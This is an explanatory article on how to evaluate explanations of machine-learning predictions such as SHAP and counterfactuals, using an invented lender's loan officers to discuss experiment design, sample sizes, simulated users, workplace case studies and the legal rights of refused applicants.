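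They criticise a 2018 evaluation of SHAP by Scott Lundberg and colleagues for a more basic flaw, which is that nobody saw the system's predictions without explanations. The evaluation tested Prescience, which predicts a patient's risk of low blood oxygen during surgery and explains the risk factors, according to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*. Five anaesthetists reviewed data from past operations, either with both the predictions and SHAP explanations or with neither. The system appeared to help them, but the predictions alone could have been responsible for the whole improvement.

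### Choosing the files and the officers

The lender needs files for which it knows the right answer. Repayment would be an awkward basis because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly note in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Errors in the records are easier to confirm, because the lender can check old files against payslips and bank statements. If it finds too few errors, it can copy mistakes its clerks have made before into correct files.

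It must then decide how many files should contain an error. Suppose 4% of the invented lender's real files do. A set of 50 files would then contain only two errors, too few to measure how often officers catch them. Putting errors in half the files would provide enough cases but could reverse the result.

| Invented case | SHAP | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records found | 40% | 60% |
| Correct files accepted | 95% | 90% |
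| Accuracy if half the files contain an error | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy if 4% of files contain an error | 92.8% | 88.8% |

In every 1,000 real files, officers using the counterfactual explainer would find 8 more errors but send back 48 more correct files. It would be better only if missing an error cost the lender more than six times as much as a needless check. The lender can include extra errors in the experiment as long as it reports the top two rows separately and recalculates the total for its real files. Even then, officers who find an error in every second file may look harder than usual, so a smaller test with the normal mix would also be useful.

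The participants should be loan officers. The Dagstuhl report suggests that online participants could stand in for job applicants in a study of hiring software, but it warns that specialists such as hiring managers are harder to imitate. Someone who has never read a credit file might miss an error that any officer would notice, or need an explanation that no officer would. But taking part would take officers away from their daily work, as AIhub reports it did for the fraud analysts.

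### Allocating explainers and planning the analysis

In a between-person design, the lender randomly assigns each officer to one explainer. In a within-person design, every officer uses both. The lender randomly chooses which files each officer sees with SHAP, and has half the officers start with SHAP and half with the counterfactual explainer. Varying the order spreads the effects of practice and tiredness evenly across the two explainers, unlike the fixed order in the fraud experiments.

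Even if the order of the explainers varies, an officer who learns from the counterfactual sentences that debt often matters may keep checking the debt field after switching to SHAP. This would make the two explainers look more alike than they are. If a pilot with a few officers shows much carry-over, the lender should use a separate group for each explainer, even though that would require many more people.

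Before any officer opens a file, the lender should write down its hypothesis, main measure, number of officers, rules for excluding data and method of analysis. Depositing this plan in a dated public record is called preregistration. The plan matters because testing many measures makes a false positive more likely. If the explainers were equally good and the lender compared them on 15 unrelated measures, it would have a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. Jesus and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grew.

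The analysis also has to allow for the fact that some officers are better than others and some errors are easier to find. A mixed-effects model does this by estimating

log-odds of a correct judgement = a + b × E + officer + file

where E is 1 for the counterfactual explainer and 0 for SHAP, and the last two terms stand for the officer's skill and the file's easiness. The lender wants to know b, the effect of switching explainers. It should also let b differ between officers, since some may benefit more than others. A simple test that treated every judgement as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

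Drawing each officer's files from a pool of several hundred makes the result less dependent on a few individual files. If every officer saw the same 50, one file in which the SHAP chart happened to put the wrong record at the top could affect dozens of judgements.

### How many officers the lender needs

Suppose that officers judge 70% of the test files correctly with SHAP, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If all judgements were independent, the number needed with each explainer would be

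n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many judgements.

But judgements by the same officer are not independent. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.05. This sounds negligible, but it means that officers' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about ten points, so many would be below 60% or above 80%. If each officer judges 50 files, the lender has to multiply the number of judgements by

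1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45.

That makes about 4,300 judgements, or 87 officers, for each explainer. Giving each officer more files helps little. The lender would still need 69 officers per group with 200 files each, and 63 with unlimited files, because the main uncertainty then comes from which officers happened to be in each group.

A within-person design, in which each officer uses both explainers, avoids most of this uncertainty. An officer's general skill affects both sets of results equally, so it cancels out when the lender compares them.

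| Design (invented case) | Files per officer | Officers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each officer uses one explainer | 50 | 174 |
| Each officer uses one explainer | 200 | 138 |
| Each officer uses both, and all benefit equally | 25 with each explainer | 48 |
| Each officer uses both, and benefits vary | 25 with each explainer | 79 |

The last row assumes that the gain from switching explainers varies between officers with a standard deviation of ten points. The lender won't know this figure or the correlation of 0.05 before it starts, but a pilot could provide rough estimates. If the lender has only 30 officers, it should calculate what difference they could detect before asking for their time.

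Few published studies come near these numbers. The 2024 fraud experiment had 500 decisions in each condition. Even if these were independent, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy only if the rise was about six points or more. The 2026 audit of SHAP variants had 37 participants.

In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Of these, 88% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no calculation like the one above. Only 14 of the 220 papers aimed solely at domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers.

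Nevertheless, 150 of the papers stated conclusions about users or people in general, and 127 of these had not justified their sample size. This classification is strict, since a single sentence such as "people prefer" was enough for a paper to count. Peters and Carman also found no clear evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061), but the difference became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027).

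They advise justifying the sample size, reporting participants' relevant background and stating how far the conclusions extend. A careful lender would therefore report that its own officers found more errors with one explainer in certain kinds of files, rather than claim that counterfactuals help people more than SHAP.

### Screening explainers with simulated users

A lender with six candidate explainers can't test all of them on its officers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes narrowing the list by training a program to do the participants' task. The program receives what a person would see, including the explanation, and learns from examples with the right answers. Its accuracy on new examples shows whether that information is enough to work out the answer.

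They compared such programs with online workers, 20 per condition. One task was to say whether increasing a feature would raise a model's prediction. Another was to detect whether a model had learned from data in which someone had filled in missing ages with the average age.

| Task and information shown | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of increasing a feature** | | |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
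| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| **Detecting the filled-in ages** | | |
| Predictions without explanations | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |

Large differences between programs matched large differences between people, and the best explainer changed with the task. If a well-trained program can't find wrong records with a certain chart, even when it also receives everything else officers would use, such as payslips, the chart probably lacks the necessary information, and the lender can drop it.

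A program's success with an explainer is much weaker evidence about how people will do than its failure is. With SHAP, the program detected the filled-in ages every time, while people detected them only two thirds of the time. A program also can't be misled the way a person can. SHAP made the program slightly better at judging the effect of a feature, but people's accuracy with SHAP had a 95% interval of about 35% to 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some people may have thought that a positive SHAP value meant that increasing the feature would raise the prediction.

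*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the method to the fraud task and, like the 2024 experiment, found no significant difference between the three explainers. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because two tests with limited samples can easily miss the same difference.

Language models can take the place of human participants without being trained for the task. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models versions of five earlier human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

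This is less impressive than it looks, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions scores 0.5 or more half the time. Two recent Claude models scored −0.5 on the model-improvement task, where two of the three dashboards used SHAP.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a ranking can fail. A language model may misjudge how well people do with each explanation and still rank the explanations correctly, as long as its errors are similar. Suppose officers are right 75% of the time with the counterfactual explainer and 70% with SHAP. A language model that underestimates the counterfactual explainer by two points and overestimates SHAP by six would estimate 73% and 76%, and wrongly rank SHAP higher. The smaller the true difference, the more easily this happens. The lender is looking for a difference of about five points, where a language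 model is least reliable.

A simulated officer could also do well because the language model already knows that debt is risky, whatever the explanation contains. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict how other models would respond to changes in familiar datasets, including one on German loans. It got 74% of the directions right from explanations it had written itself without using an explainer, and did no better, at 70%, with explanations that the researchers' own system had checked against the model being explained.

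Researchers who use these methods generally don't present them as replacements for people. *ConSim* (2025) calls its simulated users an approximation that can motivate later human studies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers first check that a language model reproduces known human results. The lender could do this with its pilot data, but agreement on a few old explainers wouldn't guarantee agreement on a new one. Simulation can help the lender choose which two explainers to test and find confusing instructions, but the lender has to test with officers to learn whether they benefit.

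### Designs that others can reuse

Results are hard to compare when researchers design every experiment from scratch, so participants in the Dagstuhl seminar drafted designs that others could adapt. One design closely resembles the lender's comparison. A nurse has one free intensive-care bed and must choose which of ten patients gets it. The nurse first chooses alone and then sees a model's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group of nurses sees only the ranking, another also gets counterfactual explanations, and a third gets feature attributions that compare two patients.

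The model's advice is right in 80% of the cases, and the researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice. They measure whether nurses choose the right patient, how far down the correct ranking their choice is, and whether they follow the advice when they should. Afterwards, the nurses fill in questionnaires about trust and satisfaction. In an optional final task, they predict the model's ranking for new patients.

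A lender could replace the patients with loan files and keep most of this design, but it would have to add a placebo group and calculate its own sample size. It should also reconsider asking officers to make a first decision alone, since this can change how they behave.

The seminar recommends showing each participant 20 tumour images, of which the model gets three wrong, because more mistakes could destroy their trust. Three mistakes are too few to measure how well one participant spots errors, since the only possible scores are none, a third, two thirds and all. The lender should test each officer on more mistakes, and could keep them rare by giving each officer more files over several days. If it then published the files with personal details removed, along with its instructions and analysis, another lender could repeat the experiment and check whether the result depended on the officers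 who took part.

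## Running a case study in a workplace

The lender can run an experiment to learn whether its officers find more wrong records with one explainer than with another. Someone has to watch the officers work to learn how they find those records and whether they still read the explanations when many files are waiting, because an experiment reveals much less about either.

Social scientists would call this a case study. In Robert Yin's textbook version, researchers study one setting in depth while normal life goes on. They draw on several sources, such as interviews, documents and direct observation, and test rival explanations for what they see. For example, if officers catch more errors after a new explainer arrives, the explainer may be the reason, or a manager may have reminded them to check payslips.

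### The other meaning of "case study"

In many machine-learning papers, researchers do a case study by running their method on a dataset, printing a few outputs beside SHAP's and explaining why theirs are clearer. This is much smaller than a case study in a workplace, since nobody else has to use the outputs.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) use the term in this sense in *XALIGN*, but are more careful about what they claim. Their software displays rules taken from a model next to attributions from Tree SHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME, so users can see where the methods disagree. For one case study, they trained a model on German credit data and read the plots themselves. They noted, for example, that all three attribution methods linked savings below 100 Deutschmarks to a higher predicted risk, but agreed less about age. No loan officer took part, so the case study shows what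 the display contains but does not test whether it would help a lender.

They also interviewed three experts, who each thought aloud during a single session with weather data. All three agreed that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model made its prediction. The researchers call this initial feedback and say the next step is long-term case studies.

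To turn such a demonstration into a case study in Yin's sense, researchers need to give the participants, however many there are, a real decision to make and enough time for the novelty to wear off. They also need to record what people did as well as what they said, and the study must be able to produce evidence against the new explainer. If the researchers want to claim an advantage over SHAP, the same people must have worked with SHAP too.

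### From choosing the case to coding the notes

Researchers should choose a case for what it could disprove. A good choice is a workplace where the explainer is most likely to help, because failure there would count against it almost everywhere, though success would mean less. In a workplace where the explainer seems unlikely to help, success would be stronger evidence than failure. A team that can study two workplaces could choose one of each.

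Before the first visit, the researchers write down what they expect to see if the explainer helps and if it doesn't. Otherwise, almost any result can look like success. For example, an enthusiast could interpret more time spent on each file as a sign that officers are thinking harder, or less time as a sign that the explanation has made the work easier.

Researchers then collect several kinds of evidence, because each has a different weakness. Interviews can uncover reasoning that nobody could observe, but people misremember and leave things out. Observers see what people do, but people may behave differently when watched. Software logs cover the days when no observer is present, but they don't record why anyone opened a document. Asking people to think aloud can reveal some of those reasons, although it can make them pay more attention to an explanation than they normally would.

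Someone outside the team should code the material, which means sorting each passage of the notes into categories such as "the explanation changed what the officer checked". A second coder does the same independently. Simple agreement between them can be misleading, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

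Suppose two coders read 100 passages, each puts 10 in that category, and they agree about 90 passages. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% agreement, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The coders agree on only five of the ten passages that each selected, so they should probably define the category more clearly.

Finally, the researchers look for episodes that don't fit their account. If they believe officers use the explanation to decide which record to open, they should search the notes for officers who opened the right record before reading the explanation.

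### Eighteen months with a hospital's developers and clinicians

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) is an 18-month case study of a team in Trondheim, Norway, that was developing software to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder. The model estimates an infant's risk from a three-minute video. Identifying the disorder before six months benefits children, but specialists usually can't diagnose it confidently until a child is one or two. The specialists rely heavily on intuition, and one described the judgement as a "gut feeling".

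One researcher wore scrubs and spent 73 hours observing the clinicians. The researchers also attended ten of the development team's meetings and held eight interviews with its members. Three clinicians tried the software on nine infants. To limit any effect on the infants' care, the developers showed each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations like those from SHAP and similar methods. They first asked the clinicians what they needed, but the clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions.

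| Infant | Predicted risk | Clinicians' own view | What the clinicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | In line with the prediction | Welcomed the agreement and asked nothing |
| 2 | 1% | Slightly worried | Asked to see what the model had seen in the video |
| 3 | 8% | No signs of the disorder | Used a new graph to find and rewatch the riskiest part |
| 4–7 and 9 | Close to the clinicians' view | Close to the prediction | Consulted the graph and largely agreed |
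| 8 | 76% | Low risk | Rewatched the video, did a further assessment and planned closer monitoring |

The developers got the idea for the graph from watching clinicians work. When three clinicians disagreed about a child, one of them replayed the same ten seconds of video, pointing, until the other two saw the signs as well. They put little of this into words. The developers concluded that clinicians might deal with the model in the same way, so they graphed the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video. With infant 3, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians rewatched that part, noticed a clenched fist and judged that, without other signs, it was probably a coincidence. One of them said, "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees."

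This seems to conflict with *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, in which Obaidi and colleagues found interviews the most productive way to collect people's needs at a German IT consultancy. But they did not try observation, and the staff they interviewed already used the software, whereas the clinicians had never worked with such a model.

### Miller's evaluative AI

Sporsem and colleagues use the idea of evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, to interpret the graph. Miller criticises systems that recommend an answer and then defend it, because people tend to accept or dismiss the recommendation too readily. An evaluative system offers evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the decision to the person. In Miller's example, software for diagnosing skin cancer rules out unlikely conditions, then lists what supports and what contradicts each remaining one.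 This takes more effort from the user, so it is less suited to quick, low-stakes decisions.

The graph only partly fits this idea. Clinicians could check the prediction against their own judgement, but the software still gave one overall risk, and the graph showed where the model detected signs of the disorder but not what they were. The lender could get about as close to the idea by making the bars of its SHAP chart clickable. An officer who wondered about the long bar for income could click it to see the payslip and judge whether the recorded salary was right.

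### What nine infants can show

A single clinic was enough to refute the developers' assumption that clinicians need technical explanations before they will take a prediction seriously. The case also suggests that the graph appealed to the clinicians because it fitted the way they already settled disagreements. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since they couldn't describe what they wanted.

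The case study can't show that the graph improves diagnosis, because the clinicians had already made their decisions and Sporsem and colleagues don't report which infants turned out to have cerebral palsy. About nine in ten infants in the screening programme don't have it, so there is about a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that none of nine randomly chosen infants has it. A model that gave every infant a low risk would have agreed with these clinicians at least as often as the real one did.

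The specialist and the model seriously disagreed only about infant 8. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?", and the infant then did poorly on the further assessment. The prediction may have prompted sensible caution, or it may have been a false alarm that made an expert doubt a sound judgement. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians who see the graph may wrongly assume that the model reasons as they do, and trust it too much.

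The case also does not show that the graph is better than SHAP, because the clinicians saw the nine predictions either alone or with the graph, never with SHAP. Growing familiarity with the software could also explain their warmer response, since they saw the graph only from the third infant onward. Two of the paper's four authors were also informants, and one of them may profit from the software. To reduce the risk of bias, the other two collected and analysed all the data.

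### How data scientists read SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) examined how well data scientists understand the SHAP plots they use at work. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then built six such problems into an exercise on predicting who earns more than $50,000. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, so that the model's predictions jumped at 38.

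Eleven data scientists worked through the exercise under observation. Five used SHAP, and the other six used plots of an additive model, which needs no explainer. On average, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems, even though any sign of suspicion or confusion counted as noticing, and only four spotted the false ages. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user checked the ages with a statistical test, got the same pattern as the plot and concluded, "All's good!" The same person reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

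The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, 97 of whom saw SHAP plots. They asked participants to describe what the score on each plot's axis meant. The results below combine both tools.

| Type of plot | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the label | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| Effect of one feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
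| Overall importance of features | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Someone who describes a chart poorly may still use it correctly, just as people can use a thermometer without being able to define temperature. But many participants thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers, which would mislead them. SHAP users also did worse on factual questions about their plots than users of the additive model.

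About half of the participants saw plots with the feature names shuffled so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident in the model than the other participants were, but no less confident in the explanations, and about as willing to deploy the model. Only 18% of all survey participants rated the model as unready. People with more machine-learning experience were more cautious.

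### Whether later studies agree

Everyone in the 2020 study had some kind of plot, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. It shares its first author with the 2020 study, so it isn't an independent replication. Participants answered five multiple-choice questions about similar data.

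| | No tool | SHAP plots | Interactive tool with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 42.4% | 41.7% |
| Minutes spent | 19.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Hints used, out of five | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would have scored 40%, and SHAP users did barely better. Two other groups, who used static or interactive plots of an additive model, scored 44.2% and 40.9%. The researchers attribute these low scores to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

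However, the design put the groups with charts at a disadvantage. For each question, the researchers wrote one wrong answer that would look right to someone glancing at the charts, and people without charts were less likely to be misled by it. The group without a tool had to find or write code for its own analysis, but it used twice as many hints as the SHAP group, and one hint contained a chart that the other groups saw from the start. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ready-made plots can stop people from investigating further, but weaker evidence that SHAP generally makes understanding worse.

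Other researchers have found similar confusion about what SHAP values are. In two studies in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, participants chose the correct description of SHAP from four options about 32% and 24% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They were no better at recognising the rival method, Occlusion-1, so the difficulty isn't unique to SHAP. The confusion also appears in published research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business papers that used SHAP or LIME and quotes claims that a positive SHAP value means a factor promotes the outcome in the real world.

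Trust may even fall as understanding grows. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared six kinds of chart, two of them from SHAP, in seven loan scenarios with biased models, and found that trust was lower when comprehension was better. Lower trust was the right response because the models were biased, so an officer who is enthusiastic about a chart may not have understood it.

### Case studies that rest on a few ratings

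Several recent SHAP case studies nevertheless rely on what a few people said about the explanations. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) had the most promising setting. The car maker BMW uses a model to suggest how much it should contribute to repairs as a gesture of goodwill. The researchers showed 23 people, including 11 who work with the model's suggestions, four ways of presenting the explanations. About half preferred a written version, which ranks the features but can't show how much each one mattered. When asked whether the explanation increased their trust and would speed up the work, the median answer to both was "agree".

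The preference is useful to know because it surprised the researchers, who had expected people to favour rules. But they also conclude that all groups agreed about the benefits, which misreads a statistical test. The test found no significant differences between the groups, but with groups of 11, six and six people, it could easily have missed a large one. Even if the groups had given identical answers, each could have contained people who disagreed with the statement.

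The survey also didn't examine any goodwill decisions. The company could have logged when assessors departed from the model's suggestion and had someone review a sample of those cases. Haas and colleagues recommend monitoring decisions for signs of blind trust or blind distrust, which would be a good start on a proper case study.

*ContextualSHAP* tested its written explanations of a liver-disease model on five laypeople and two doctors. On average, the laypeople rated their understanding 1.55 out of 5 with the SHAP chart alone, 2.64 with plain text and 3.28 with text adapted to the context. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.90 and 4.20. With only five laypeople, one person who rated the adapted text three points above the plain text could have produced nearly all of the laypeople's increase from 2.64 to 3.28.

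The adapted text also contains information that doesn't come from the prediction model. In the published example, a language model writes that a patient's high level of one enzyme is "possibly due to alcohol use". SHAP values can't support that statement. A reader might feel better informed without learning any more about how the prediction model reached its result. The paper calls its findings preliminary, and a follow-up study could ask readers which of the text's statements describe the prediction model.

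In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi, 2026), ten software researchers rated explanations of a model that searches issue reports for shortcuts in a program's design that cause problems later. Five preferred LIME, four preferred SHAP and one found them equally good, which is too close a split to favor either method. Their accessibility ratings differed more, at 4.0 out of 5 for LIME and 2.4 for SHAP.

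Sutoyo and colleagues mention that the explanations sometimes highlighted irrelevant words such as "camel", and they attribute this to the explanation methods. But the example they print is from a software project called Camel, and the model might have learned to rely on the project's name. The study would have been more informative if it had asked the experts to work out from a LIME or SHAP chart whether the model did this, which is an interpretive task with a right answer.

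### An observation plan for the lender's officers

The invented lender plans a twelve-week study at one branch with eight loan officers. It chooses a branch where most known errors are repaid loans still listed as open in the file. The counterfactual sentences often mention debt, so they should be most likely to help here. If the first study goes well, the lender will run a harder test at a branch with many mistyped salaries.

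All eight officers start with the SHAP chart. Four switch to the counterfactual sentences after four weeks and the other four after eight. After the switch, the lender expects officers to open the loan records more often before deciding, and to find more loans wrongly listed as open. It also writes down what it would expect to see if something else caused these changes.

| Possible explanation (invented case) | What the lender would see |
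|---|---|
| The sentence leads officers to the wrong record | Officers open the loan record after the sentence appears and before they decide |
| Officers use the sentence only to justify decisions | They decide first, then copy its wording into the rejection note |
| The sentence is merely new | Officers check more records at first, then return to their old habits |
| A manager has told everyone to check more | All eight officers change in the same week, whichever explainer they have |
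| Officers are careful because someone is watching | The logs show fewer checks on days without an observer |

The software logs which documents officers open and when they decide, but not whether they read the sentence. The lender leaves the sentence in view rather than hiding it behind a button and counting clicks, because officers who have to click may read it less often. An observer spends one day a week at the branch, and each officer does two think-aloud sessions on old files, away from normal work. Within a day of each visit, the observer goes through a few logged files with the officer and asks about specific actions, such as "You opened the bank statement here. What made you do that?"

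The lender promises the officers that their managers won't see notes about individuals. Otherwise the officers might pretend to read the explanations carefully while the observer is there.

A colleague from another department rechecks 500 of the branch's files from scratch. If 4% of files contain an error, this will find about 20 errors. The observer can reconstruct each one from the logs and interviews, but 20 is far too few to compare the explainers' success rates, so that comparison is left to the experiment. Someone then removes the explainers' names and any quoted sentences from the notes before two coders from outside the project sort them.

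The coders set aside files for closer study if the officer ignored a sentence that pointed to the wrong record, or found an error that the sentence hadn't mentioned. An officer who catches a mistyped salary when the sentence is about debt may have a habit worth teaching to the others, such as comparing the salary with the payslip before looking at the prediction. If officers catch most errors through habits like this, the lender should drop its claim that the sentences are responsible, even if the branch found more errors after the sentences were introduced.

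## Testing explanations with the people a decision affects

An officer can catch a mistyped salary by comparing it with the payslip. A rejected applicant knows their real salary but can't see the recorded figure unless the lender shows it to them. Officers also read hundreds of explanations and can learn which ones are useful, while most applicants get a single letter. The explainer that works better for officers may therefore be the wrong one for applicants.

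*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two things a loan applicant might do with an explanation. Contesting aims to reverse a past decision, for example because the lender had its facts wrong or relied on an unacceptable reason. Recourse aims to change the outcome next time and assumes the refusal was sound. The lender's interests roughly match those of applicants who seek recourse, but may differ from those of applicants who contest, because an error that comes to light could damage trust in the lender or expose it to legal claims.

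Suresh and colleagues found that few papers deal with contesting decisions, and experiments with laypeople often give them some other task. The experiments by Schmude and colleagues and by Shymanski and colleagues, for example, can't show whether an explanation helps someone challenge a refusal.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because a credit agency, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency claimed its method was a trade secret and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her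 equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The explanation is mainly meant to let the person give their point of view and contest the decision. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see (court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

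The judgment partly supports counterfactual explanations. The Austrian court may decide that it is enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. But people must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, and a letter that mentions only debt wouldn't show that the invented lender's model also uses income. A SHAP chart would list both, but it might not be intelligible, as the judgment requires.

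This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, a condition the court had interpreted broadly in 2023. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The invented lender uses its own model and its officers make the decisions, so the right might not apply if they really exercise judgement.

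Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers significant decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decision isn't fully automated (the text is reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). People who believe that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* says the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the article may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, but it could matter a great deal for lenders whose officers make the final decision.

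Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms as the Act's general starting date. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but not this article. The right depends on a system being high-risk, yet the rules that classify credit models as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. Read literally, the Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. A lender with an old model might therefore argue that its applicants can't rely on Article 86.

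In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. But the regulation's official commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice could cite "length of employment" without saying how long would be enough. Shanklin and colleagues showed that which reasons rank highest can also depend on how the lender ranks them.

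| Rule | What the applicant can get | What it should help them work out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, right to an explanation | How the company used their data to reach the result | Whether they have grounds to contest it |
| GDPR, right of access | Their own data | Whether the records are correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Whether the system's role and the main grounds were acceptable |
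| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Which facts to check, and roughly what to improve |

The right-hand column is partly interpretation. For example, the paragraph of Article 86 that creates the right doesn't mention contesting decisions, though BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge them. None of these rules explicitly requires the lender to tell applicants how to succeed next time, so a letter could comply with the law and still leave an applicant with no idea what to do.

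### What legal experts thought of SHAP

*The explanation dialogues* asked legal experts whether several kinds of explanation would help a bank's customers contest a refusal. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in European data protection law and AI, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. In the questionnaire, the experts played the role of the bank's legal consultant.

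The bank in the scenario refused anyone whose predicted risk was 0.5 or more. Experts considered two refused customers, one whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had misclassified. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: SHAP, counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and if-then rules from another called LORE.

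| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Could customers use it to contest? |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | Generally no |
| SHAP, this customer | 8 | Evenly split |
| DiCE counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE rules | 4 | No, or undecided |

One expert couldn't see how to build a coherent argument for a customer's creditworthiness from the SHAP chart of the whole model. Opinions of the individual chart were more mixed. It might at least show customers "where to further inquire", and one comment was that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. This is plausible if contesting only means asking for a review, because a customer who sees an unfamiliar debt on the chart can query it without knowing what a SHAP value is.

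One expert thought that counterfactuals would let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought counterfactuals would make customers happy by showing them how to improve their chances, but would not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Most experts doubted that either counterfactuals or individual SHAP charts would let customers verify that a decision was lawful and fair.

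These are opinions from at most nine people about what an average customer could do, and no customers took part. The experts' answers didn't differ noticeably between the two refusals, although one was a mistake. Lenders can therefore consider the experts' objections before writing their letters, but the study can't show whether SHAP or a counterfactual would help a customer recognise a wrong decision.

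### What counterfactuals can and can't reveal

Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for explanations used to contest a decision. An explanation has to give someone enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, but it does not need to give enough to overturn the decision. They consider three grounds for contesting and find that counterfactuals often do not meet even this standard.

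One ground for contesting a decision is discrimination. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill jobs after taking personality tests. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also had to show that his disorder explained the result and was irrelevant to the work. In other cases, a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough by itself to contest the decision.

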